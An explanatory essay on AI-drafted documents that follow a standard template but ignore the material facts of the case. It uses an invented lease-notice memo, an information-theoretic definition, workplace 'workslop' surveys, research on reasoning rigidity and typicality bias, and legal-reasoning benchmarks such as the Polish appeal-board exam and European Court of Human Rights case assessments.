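# AI outputs that follow the template but ignore the facts of the case

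## What it means for an output to ignore the case

Large language models now draft documents about particular situations, such as a memo on a client's dispute, an assessment of a patient or a review of a change to a program. Some of these documents look complete but ignore the facts of the case. They have the expected headings, the usual points and fluent prose, but they would read much the same if the client, the patient or the program had been different.

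The failure is hard to see because a reader can check every sentence of such a document and find nothing false. In a piece on generative AI in organizations, Fahn and Li write that length, polish and coherence were "imperfect but informative signals of effort" before AI. People can now use a model to produce these signals with almost no effort. In *AI Workslop*, De Fine Licht (2026) lists them as fluency, structure, relevant terminology and a recognizable format, and points out that people ordinarily infer from them that work is adequate.

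### Two memos on one lease

In an invented example, a lease requires a tenant to give 60 days' notice before moving out. The tenant gives 45, and the landlord's agent accepts the date by email. The tenant wants to know whether she owes rent for the missing 15 days. Her lawyer gives a model the lease, the notice and the email, and asks for a memo.

A memo might say that leases commonly set a notice period, that a tenant who gives too little notice may owe rent for the remainder, and that landlords sometimes waive such requirements. It might then advise the client to review the lease carefully and keep records of her dealings with the landlord. Every sentence would be true, but would apply equally well to a tenant who gave 75 days' notice or one whose landlord had refused the date.

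Another memo starts from the shortfall. On the lease alone, the client probably owes 15 days' rent, so the answer depends on the email. The open questions are whether the agent had authority to bind the landlord, whether accepting the date meant giving up the rent or only acknowledging when the tenant would leave, and whether the lease requires a signed waiver. The memo concludes that the client has a good argument for owing nothing if the agent had authority and the lease has no such requirement. It also tells the lawyer to check the lease, but for one specific clause, and it explains why.

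The *case* is the tenant's situation. In medicine it would be a patient's record, and in programming a repository (the files that make up a program) together with the issue to fix. A *material fact* is a fact of the case that would change the right output if it were different. The 45 days and the email are material, but the tenant's name is not. Whether a fact is material depends on the question and on the other facts. For example, the email would hardly matter if the tenant had given 75 days' notice. The *template* is the structure and stock content that all memos of this type share, such as a statement of the question, the rule, an analysis and a recommendation. Both memos follow it, which is fine. The first is a *generic output* because its content would fit most notice disputes equally well. The second has *case-specific grounding* because its content and conclusion depend on the material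 facts. Grounding comes in degrees, so a memo that dealt with the 45 days but overlooked the email would be partly grounded.

How developers grade a model's work partly determines which kind of memo it learns to write. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an output. If the criteria are "states the notice rule", "discusses waiver" and "recommends next steps", both memos earn full marks. Only the second memo meets a criterion such as "explains whether the agent's email excuses the 15-day shortfall". The model that decides whether an output meets each criterion is the *verifier*. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score outputs or choose between them, with or without a rubric. A *reward model* is a model trained to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train other models or to select among outputs. A *form-based grader* is a judge, reward model or person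 that scores structure, coverage and style without checking them against the case. Such a grader has no reason to prefer the second lease memo, so if its scores are used in training, they don't reward the model for addressing the 45 days and the email.

### The definition in symbols

Information theory gives the idea an exact form. Let $T$ be the type of task (here, a memo on a notice dispute), $X$ the case and $Y$ the output. Outputs are generic when the *mutual information* between case and output, given the task type, is low:

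$$I(X;Y\mid T) = H(Y\mid T) - H(Y\mid X,T)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about what a memo will contain, given only that it concerns a notice dispute. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the case is also known. Their difference, the mutual information, measures how much the case determines the memo. It is symmetric, so it also measures how much a reader can learn about the case from the memo, and therefore how well they could pick its file out of a stack of notice disputes.

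Suppose these disputes come in four equally common kinds, depending on whether the notice was long enough and whether there was an acceptance email. If a model writes the same memo for all four, its memos carry 0 bits of information about the kind of dispute. If its memos reflect whether the notice was too short but not whether there was an email, a reader can narrow the four kinds to two, which is 1 bit. Memos that identify the kind exactly carry 2 bits.

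Conditioning on $T$ matters because $I(X;Y)$ also counts the model's response to the task type. If a model writes lease memos for lease questions and discharge summaries for hospital questions, $I(X;Y)$ is positive even if every lease memo is identical. When the case determines the task type, $I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y\mid T)$, and only the second term measures how much the output depends on the facts.

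Strictly, mutual information describes a model's outputs over many cases. The counterpart for a single document is

$$\log \frac{p(y\mid x,t)}{p(y\mid t)}$$

which compares the document's probability given its own case with its probability given the task type alone. For the first lease memo the two are nearly equal and the logarithm is close to zero.

When the right answer varies from case to case, good work requires the mutual information between the output and the case to be well above zero. At zero, the output is statistically independent of the case, so its conclusion can't be right more often than the best fixed guess. If tenants owe rent in 70 of every 100 short-notice disputes, a model that ignores the facts does best by answering "owes rent" every time. It will then be wrong about the 30 tenants who had something like the email.

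An output can have high mutual information with the case and still ignore it. A model could open the first memo with a sentence reciting the 60 days, the 45 days and the agent's email, and leave the rest unchanged. The reader could then identify the right file, so the mutual information would be high, but the advice would be as generic as before. Names and addresses have the same effect, as in a mail-merge letter. The measure also does not distinguish correct from incorrect use of a fact. A model that told every tenant with an accepting email that she owed more rent would score as high as one that told her she owed less. Measuring only the mutual information between the material facts and the conclusion solves the problem of recited facts and names, but it still does not detect incorrect use. Tests based on the definition therefore change a fact and check whether the conclusion changes, or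 compare outputs across cases.

### Errors of other kinds

A generic memo can ignore its case without containing a false statement, and a reviewer who checks each claim against the file will then let it through. This differs from inventing a fact, usually called hallucination, as when a memo reports a confirming telephone call from the agent that never took place. A memo with an invented fact may otherwise fit its case closely. The two errors can also occur together, as when a model pads a boilerplate analysis with a court decision that does not exist.

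Reasoning wrongly about the right facts is different from ignoring them. A memo might treat the agent's email as proof that the tenant gave 60 days' notice. This is a mistake, because the email may excuse the shortfall but cannot lengthen the notice. Still, the analysis depends on the email and would have come out differently without it. A wrong conclusion alone often doesn't show which error produced it. If a memo concludes that the tenant owes 15 days' rent, the model may have considered the email and found it too weak, or it may have ignored it. To find out, one has to see what the model writes for the same tenant without the email.

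People also confuse generic output with low variety, the tendency of a model to give nearly the same answer each time someone repeats a request. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, showed that the two come apart. They trained language-model agents, which work through a task in several steps, by reinforcement learning, a method in which rewards for success shape the model's behaviour. They then examined the reasoning that the agents wrote before each action. Researchers commonly monitor such training through entropy, here the variety of the reasoning on any one input. Wang and colleagues found that this variety could hold steady while the reasoning drifted into text that suited every input equally well, a condition they named "template collapse". With $Z$ for the reasoning, the identity behind their diagnosis is

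$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

Total variety is the sum of a part that tracks the input and a part that shows up when the model tries the same input again. An estimate of the first part correlated with final task performance at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated with it slightly negatively, at −0.11 to −0.14. The experiments concern reasoning text during training and give no rate for finished documents, but the four combinations they distinguish apply to lease memos without change:

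| Memos on different leases | Repeated memos on one lease | Name in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Differ with the facts | Vary | Diverse reasoning |
| Differ with the facts | Nearly identical | Compressed reasoning |
| Much the same | Vary in wording | Template collapse |
| Much the same | Nearly identical | Low-entropy collapse |

Wang and colleagues treat diverse reasoning as the goal, since a model in training gains from trying different approaches. A lawyer might well prefer compressed reasoning, which gives the same sound answer on every request. Template collapse, in which outputs vary but ignore the facts of the case, is deceptive because someone who asks three times and gets three different-looking memos may mistake the variety for thought.

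Some documents should be the same for everyone. A landlord's move-out checklist, a standard consent form and a privacy notice all have low mutual information with the case. Low mutual information is a fault only when the right output would have had much more. The same is true for parts of a document. The paragraph stating the notice rule, for example, should read the same in every memo under the same law, whoever the client is.

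### Surveys of "workslop"

People might call the generic memo "slop", the popular word for low-grade AI content. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) says that slop has so far resisted formal definition, but lists three features that most of it shares. One is "superficial competence", a show of skill without the substance beneath it, which describes the first lease memo well. The other two are that slop takes little effort to make and is easy to mass-produce. These concern how people make and spread content, and a generic memo may have neither, since a conscientious lawyer can spend an afternoon getting one out of a model for a single client.

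The best-known figures on slop at work come from a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, which researchers from BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab published in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. The researchers coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that passes for good work but "lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task". According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of respondents had received workslop in the past month and spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes on each instance. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of all the work they received, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, from Axios, gave a much lower figure from the same survey, with 18% of those who used AI at work admitting they had sent content that was unhelpful, low-effort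 or low-quality. The difference evidently depends on how the question counts an occasional lapse.

These findings are based on impressions. Axios noted that the researchers gave respondents the definition without the word, which avoids the influence of a catchy label, but respondents still had to judge both that a colleague's work was poor and that AI had produced it. BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, also has an interest in the result, and its summary of the findings ends by promoting its platform as the remedy. The time figure needs the most care, because Liebscher, one of the researchers, told AB magazine that the nearly two hours was about 20 minutes more than the work would have taken had the sender not used AI. By that estimate, only about a sixth of that time is due to AI.

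Workslop is also a broader category than output that ignores the case. AB magazine describes it as often too long, hard to read or missing critical context, and only the last of these resembles the lease memo's problem. In one example reported to the researchers, health care providers complained of long AI-generated reports in which patients diagnosed themselves from their fitness tracker data. Those reports use the patient's own readings but are medically unsound. In RNZ's *What is workslop?*, Kate Niederhoffer of BetterUp Labs describes something closer to ignoring the case: senders who do not work out what the recipient already knows and what context the two share. But she blames a lapse in human collaboration rather than the tool. The survey cannot show which is at fault, because a memo may be generic when the model ignored the email or when the sender never supplied it.

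Later surveys have not closed these gaps. *Workslop*, a paper on a representative survey of 962 full-time US desk workers, reports that 38% had received workslop, which took up about 3.4 hours a month, and that 52.7% had sent some. People with high trust in AI and little say over its use were more likely to send it. These figures are close to those of the first survey, and de Fine Licht cites a nearly identical set from a 2026 paper by Liebscher and colleagues, so they may not be independent confirmation. Other surveys come from companies with products to sell and measure something broader. Zety, a resume-template service, found that more than half of 1,000 US workers had received workslop from a manager, as HR Dive reported, but its definition includes inaccurate work. Workday, a business software company, surveyed 3,200 employees and calculated that they spent about 37% of the time AI saved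 them correcting, clarifying or rewriting its output. Quartz linked that figure to hallucinations and errors.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) is more reassuring. In its July 2026 probability sample of 1,106 employed US adults, respondents used 66% of AI outputs across ten kinds of work task unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality. This matters especially for generic work, because a lawyer who mistakes the first lease memo for finished advice will see no reason to edit it.

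## Why a model answers the usual case instead of the one given

A lawyer who gives a model the agent's email along with the lease and the notice may still get the generic memo back. Research suggests three possible causes within the model. The model may recall the usual solution to a similar problem. Training on people's preferences can push it towards familiar text. And a reply that suits many prompts can be the most probable one for each. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles, short stories and small talk, so it explains how a model can fail to use a fact in its prompt, but not how often this happens in professional work.

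### Recalling a familiar problem

A classic puzzle starts with one pair of newborn rabbits. Each pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the monthly totals form the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so the answer is always one pair. A model that answered without extended reasoning got this right. A *reasoning model*, which writes out long working before it answers, rejected the literal reading as trivial. It reinterpreted the rabbits as "temporarily infertile", which made the usual Fibonacci solution apply again.

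Jang and colleagues call this *reasoning rigidity*. They tested it on 164 altered problems, 84 from mathematics benchmarks and 80 based on ten classic puzzles. To tell rigidity from misreading, they had a language model check whether the early part of the working took the altered condition into account. With extended reasoning on, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B took the condition into account in 96% of its attempts at the puzzles but answered correctly in only 37%, which suggests that misreading caused few of its errors. With extended reasoning off, it took the condition into account in 84% of attempts and answered correctly in 68%.

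Only the reasoning mode differed between these runs, so this is causal evidence that extended reasoning hurt Qwen3-32B on such puzzles. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% with reasoning on or off, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B did better than the ordinary model paired with it (38% against 30%). The study does not identify which part of a reasoning model's training makes it rigid.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found a similar failure on elementary-school-level problems. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese and 57 pairs with images. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, scored 86% on the original text problems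 and 30% on the altered ones. The average drop across all models was 52 points.

The altered problems had to change more than the speeds, because models handle new numbers well. Models mainly carry over the method from the original problem. In the lease memo, a model could likewise subtract 45 from 60 correctly and then apply the ordinary rule on short notice as if the agent had never replied.

Recognizing the type of problem may lower a model's accuracy. Many of the RoR-Bench images come from famous optical illusions, and Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to name the illusion, while Anthropic's usually did not. GPT-4o fell from 87% on the original images to 15% on the altered ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 63% to 38%. This is a correlation across a few models, which differ in many other ways.

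Sometimes a model gives the answer to the original problem even after the problem has been changed. *ReverseMath* (2026) reversed mathematics problems so that the model had to find a different quantity. One model worked out the correct answer, −1, then argued that a number of feet can't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem. Models reverted to the original answer more often on older benchmarks, which suggests they may have memorized the answers, since older problems have had more time to get into training data.

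People have a similar habit, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. *Experience Rot* (2026) recounts that people who have solved problems with one method keep using it when a simpler one is available. Chess experts keep attending to a familiar solution even while they say they are looking for a better one.

People and models err in opposite directions on riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles by changing a few words in each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the solver only has to count the days. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran without extended reasoning and averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1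 Pro had the smallest drop between the two sets and Claude Opus 4.6 one of the largest. A group of 100 adults scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Of the models' wrong answers to the altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

People saw the same wording and mostly answered literally, even though a question ending in "How is that possible?" could be read as an invitation to look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues argue that a model that expects a trick because nearly every riddle in its training data has one still isn't checking whether the question it was given does, even if the bet is sensible. Similarly, a model that answers "owes rent" in every short-notice dispute because most tenants do isn't checking whether this tenant does.

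The researchers also tested whether models had memorized the riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models that had memorized a riddle were more likely to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) but less likely to solve its altered version (odds ratio 0.76). This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't control what the models had memorized. But general ability doesn't easily explain it, because a more able model should do better on both versions.

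*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In one example, someone returning a rental car to an agency across the street asks whether to walk or drive. People usually walk that far, but the car has to get there too. Scores ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, and GPT-5.4 reached 70.7%, so newer models do much better. Extended reasoning added only about 3 points overall. It lowered GPT-5.4's score on intuitive physics by 27 points, though each category has only five questions. *BrainBench* is weaker evidence of recall than the paired tests because it has no ordinary versions of its questions for comparison and no formal human baseline.

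The paired tests are experiments that show changing a condition causes models to fail. They do not by themselves show that recall is the reason, because an altered problem might be harder. The evidence for recall is the correlation with memorization and the wrong answers themselves, which are often solutions to the original problem. Jang and colleagues caution that mathematics and puzzles may not represent other fields, although models also substitute familiar templates when they write programs.

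Examples in the prompt reduce the effect. When Yan and colleagues gave nine leading models one altered problem with its solution as an example, scores on other altered problems rose by 4 points on average. Five examples raised them by 10 points. Some RoR-Bench problems have no solution, and no model recognized more than 15% of these without help. One example of an unsolvable problem, together with an instruction to take the wording literally, raised GPT-4.5's recognition rate from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 3% to 11%.

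That instruction, which said that the problems were correct and that models should follow the literal wording, also tests whether models were only correcting what looked like a typing error. On the full set of text problems, it narrowed the average gap only from 52 to 47 points, so presumed typing errors seem to explain a small part of the failure. It also made models quibble over definitions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%.

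Jang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they limited how long Qwen3-32B could reason. The table gives its scores on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Change to Qwen3-32B | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 73% |
| Reasoning stopped after 2,000 tokens (word pieces) | 51% | 29% |
| Most effective of three hints to follow the problem as written | 43% | 76% |

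Stopping the reasoning early helped where the familiar solution was wrong, but made results much worse where the model needed to work through the problem. The hint helped less but did no harm. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) proposes intervening inside the model instead, redirecting its reasoning when, for example, it drifts from a problem about a single card back to the usual deck of 52. For the lease memo, the closest equivalent to the examples would be showing the model a past memo in which one unusual fact changed the outcome. None of these studies tried this on legal work.

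### Training on preferences for familiar text

After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly refine it using people's ratings of its answers. They train a reward model to predict the ratings and then adjust the language model to score well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these ratings carry a *typicality bias*: people prefer familiar, fluent and predictable text even when it is no more correct. They model the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

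$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is and $\epsilon$ is noise. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under the base model, before any refinement, and stands for how familiar the text is. The weight $\alpha$ measures raters' bias toward familiar text, with zero meaning no bias.

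*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more familiar answer tended to be rated more helpful, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure familiarity. This evidence is correlational. Familiar text may also be clearer, in which case raters were right to prefer it.

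The consequence for the trained model follows mathematically. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from the base model, with a strength $\beta$. The best policy under that penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which increases the odds of answers that were already more likely under the base model. If two answers are equally useful and the base model's odds are 3 to 1 for one over the other, a $\gamma$ of 2 raises them to 9 to 1.

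Applied to the two lease memos, the formula shows when this training favours the generic one. Let $d$ be the generic memo's lead in log-probability under the base model, and let $u$ be how much more useful raters find the grounded memo. After training, the log-odds of the generic memo over the grounded one are

$$d + \frac{\alpha d - u}{\beta}$$

The training therefore favours the generic memo only when $\alpha d$ is greater than $u$. When raters check the memos against the file, $u$ is large, which helps the grounded memo. When raters look only at form, they see no difference in usefulness, so $u$ is close to zero and the training favours the more familiar memo.

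Typicality bias leads to generic output only where the base model already tends toward it, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ depends on the prompt. If the base model's most likely memo already dealt with the email, sharpening would make that memo even more likely.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026), Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training and had them write short stories at each stage. Training made the stories more predictable. Measured by a base model from the other family, they became 7 to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% less for Zephyr. But nearly all of this change came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then slightly reversed it, although the stories were still more familiar to each family's own final model. In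 these two families, preference data can't be the main reason the writing became more predictable to an outside model.

The same study tested whether training also makes a model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge, and found almost no change. When choosing the better of two stories, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, and the statistical upper bound on the growth was about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. The judges had a more serious weakness in grounding. Shown a story that fitted the prompt and one written for a different prompt, they preferred the fitting story only 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

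Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that models can be too varied as well as too uniform. On opinion surveys, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the four small models tested. On programming problems, two models wrote programs that were more similar in structure than people's, and two wrote programs that were less similar. Further training on human answers moved variety towards the human level, whether a model had started with too much or too little. In the surveys, about 3,000 examples brought the typical ratio within 10% of the human one, though smaller amounts made one model worse. This is causal evidence about fine-tuning, but it concerns variety among answers to a single prompt, and a model can give varied answers while ignoring the facts of the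 case.

The same limit applies to *verbalized sampling*, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, which asks a model for several answers together with their probabilities. It increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that it does about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini similarly asked a model for a story that it would give a probability under 10%, and the stories were no less predictable. Five drafts of the lease memo would help only if one dealt with the email and the lawyer picked that one. The formula suggests that a more direct remedy is to have raters check answers against the facts, so that $u$ is large.

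### The most probable reply

Preference training can only sharpen leanings that a model already has, so it doesn't explain why a base model would lean towards generic text. Early work on chatbots gives one answer. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on film subtitles to predict the next line of dialogue. The network ranked "I don't know" above "My name is Robert" as a reply to "What is your name?", and ranked "I don't know" first when asked its age. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of all its replies.

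Suppose that 20% of people who are asked their name in the training data reply "I don't know", and the other 80% give one of 100 names, all equally common. Each name then has a probability of only 0.8%, so a system that always picks the most probable reply will always say "I don't know", even though four in five people gave a name. This happens because the specific replies split their probability among many alternatives, while everyone who doesn't give a name says the same thing.

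Training doesn't cause the problem in this example, because a model that learns to predict replies does so better when it uses the message. If the system drew replies at random according to their probabilities, it would give a name 80% of the time. But random drawing doesn't help when the alternatives are evasive too. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) gives the example of a system that varies between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest".

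Li and colleagues instead changed the rule for picking a reply. With $x$ for the message and $y$ for the reply, their system looks for the reply with the highest value of

$$\log p(y\mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, the rule picks the most probable reply. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes replies that are probable whatever the message. In the example, suppose "I don't know" makes up 10% of all replies in the data and each name 0.01%. With $\lambda$ at 1, the rule picks the reply whose probability the question raises by the largest factor. The question makes "I don't know" twice as likely (from 10% to 20%) and each name 80 times as likely (from 0.01% to 0.8%), so the rule picks a name.

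When $\lambda$ is 1, this is the earlier log ratio for a single document, but without the task type. We can also rewrite the rule to include $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the message given the reply. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that "I don't know" can follow almost any question, so the question is hard to guess from it.

The researchers left the trained network unchanged and used the new rule only to pick replies. On film dialogue, the share of distinct words in the output more than tripled, and a standard measure of overlap with the real replies rose by 36%. On Twitter conversations, human raters preferred a variant of the rule to the original system, although they had been told to favour specific replies. This is good causal evidence that picking the most probable reply made these systems' replies generic, although the new rule also included a term for length.

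The new rule rewards replies for being specific, whether or not they are right. The film system now answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world", and one of its answers to "How old are you?" was "Long". Subtracting $\log p(y)$ also penalizes ordinary fluent wording, which led to ungrammatical replies until the researchers limited the penalty to the first few words.

These networks were tiny by current standards, and the 32% shouldn't be applied to modern assistants, which usually pick words at random from the likely ones and handle much longer prompts. But the arithmetic may still apply to documents with many possible specific versions and only a few generic ones. "Review the lease carefully" suits almost any notice dispute, whereas an analysis of the agent's authority could be written in many ways, each of them unlikely. A lawyer can apply a version of the remedy by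 hand, asking for several drafts and keeping one whose reasoning would let a colleague tell which client it was for.

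## Evidence from legal work

Lawyers learn to write legal analysis in a standard order, and a model can follow that order without using the client's facts. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) describes IRAC, the version common in the United States. The writer names the legal *issue*, states the *rule* that governs it, *applies* the rule to the facts and draws a *conclusion*. To apply the rule, the writer picks out the facts that matter most under it and works out how they affect the outcome.

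In one example, a US federal court has to decide where a company has its principal place of business, which the rule defines as the place from which senior officers direct the company. The company sells most of its goods in Texas and has a factory in Florida, but its chief executive and board work in California. The application step is to identify the chief executive and board as the officers the rule refers to, so the answer is California.

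Once a lawyer has named the issue, the rule can come from a textbook and the conclusion from a guess, but the application has to come from the client's file. In the lease-notice memo, a generic application paragraph might read:

> Here, the lease requires 60 days' notice. If the tenant's notice did not meet this requirement, she may owe rent for the remaining period, unless the landlord waived the requirement.

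The word "here" suggests that the paragraph will apply the rule, but it only repeats the rule in conditional form. Applying the rule would require using the 45 days and the agent's email.

### How benchmarks score the application step

LegalBench has 162 tasks, many of them designed by legal professionals. In its rule-application tasks, a model explains how a rule applies to a set of facts. According to *Task organization*, Hazy Research's guide to the benchmark, these tasks test whether the explanation shows the correct legal inferences. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that a person with legal training graded the explanations by hand, scoring correctness and analysis separately.

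The two scores differ because an explanation can state the rule, the facts and the outcome correctly without connecting them. For example, "The board works in California, so the principal place of business is California" is correct, but it omits the inference that board members are the officers the rule refers to. The analysis score was therefore an early measure of whether an explanation applied the rule to the facts, separate from whether its statements were true.

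Later benchmarks divide legal reasoning into parts that are easier to count. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much of an expert's IRAC outline a model's reasoning covers, and uses an LLM judge to grade the logic separately. *PLawBench* (2026) gives 5 points for each critical fact an answer identifies and 10 for each reasoning step, if the steps are in the right order. A model could earn the fact points by reciting the facts, so the reasoning points are better evidence that it applied the law to them.

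*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) scores whether an answer addresses each issue and whether it reaches the right conclusion on it. Its guide for annotators is lenient about facts. Suppose a party argues that a penalty was excessive because the violations were few and minor. An answer that only discusses whether the penalty was too harsh can still count as addressing the issue, even if it never mentions the number of violations. This is fair to answers that make the same legal point in other words, but it also gives credit to generic discussion.

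### The Polish appeal-board exam

Poland's National Board of Appeal decides disputes over public contracts, such as a bidder's complaint that a public body wrongly rejected its offer. Candidates for the board take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues gave this exam to three then-current models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model with 11 billion parameters. The researchers did not see the exam in advance, kept to the candidates' time limits and submitted the models' work uncorrected. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search legislation, commentary and past rulings.

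On the 50 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude answered only 30 questions before time ran out and got 20 right.

In the written case, a public buyer had rejected a bid because one of the bidder's documents was incomplete. In the official answer, the bidder wins the appeal. The buyer's announcement that its specifications could change had led to the gap, so the buyer should have asked the bidder to complete the document. The announcement is a material fact, much like the agent's email in the lease dispute.

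No model reached the pass mark of 50 out of 100, and the exam committee found fundamental errors that would have disqualified all three anyway. GPT-4.1 came closest. Its judgment looked almost professional, and at first it seemed legally valid even to the committee. On closer reading, the committee found that the judgment cited only provisions already quoted in the case description, added past rulings that did not fit, and created a legal problem that the facts did not raise. Claude's ruling was largely correct, but it copied much of its account of the facts from the case description, and its reasoning contradicted itself. Bielik cited provisions from the description without interpreting them.

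Karp and colleagues report that all three judgments also named a panel of three members, although the case had a panel of one. The models may have given the usual panel instead of the actual one, since according to the official answer the board's president may reduce a panel to one member. But the researchers blame their own team's limited knowledge of procedure, and in their detailed account of Claude's judgment they describe the opposite error.

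In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 extracted the facts needed for the formal checks, such as dates, fees and whether the bidder had notified the buyer, with about 98% accuracy, so poor reading does not explain the low marks. The model instead had difficulty working out what the facts meant for the dispute.

Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mark the same three judgments. Its prompt contained the marking criteria and the official answers. The table lists the committee's mark before GPT-4o's.

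| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logical flow (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

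GPT-4o and the committee gave the two larger models' judgments nearly the same marks for language. They disagreed most on the law and the facts, where GPT-4o gave every judgment close to full marks. The committee's totals were 29 points apart from best to worst, while GPT-4o's were 5. GPT-4o had the official answers and could have checked the judgments against them, but its marks resembled those of a grader that judges only form.

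The exam is vivid evidence, but it covers only one written case and three judgments. The committee knew that AI had written the judgments, and Karp and colleagues give no human candidates' marks for comparison. Their search system matched texts by wording and sometimes returned provisions from unrelated statutes, so it may have caused some of the misapplied law. The zeros for legal provisions cover invented, irrelevant and misapplied provisions, so they don't measure only failures to apply the law to the facts.

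### Cases from the European Court of Human Rights

GPT-5.4, a newer model that OpenAI released in March 2026, did better on a comparable task. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave the model the facts of 30 recent cases on freedom of expression and a list of the precedents that the Court had cited. The model had to write an assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation of Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

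The Court's reasoning in such cases has four steps:

1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in national law?
3. Did it serve a legitimate aim, such as national security or the prevention of crime?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society? This depends on how pressing the need was, whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the state gave sufficient reasons.

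The researchers compared three prompts. One gave no strategy, one set out a legal expert's four steps, and one had the model work out a strategy from the Court's official guide to Article 10. Three senior law students then rated the assessments for 22 of the cases against the Court's reasoning.

| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness (out of 5) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
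| Expert's four steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always predicting a violation | n/a | n/a | 77% |

GPT-5.4 could already follow the template, since it produced nearly all the steps without instructions. The expert's prompt made the assessments more comprehensive but did not improve the predictions. Comprehensiveness and correct prediction were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

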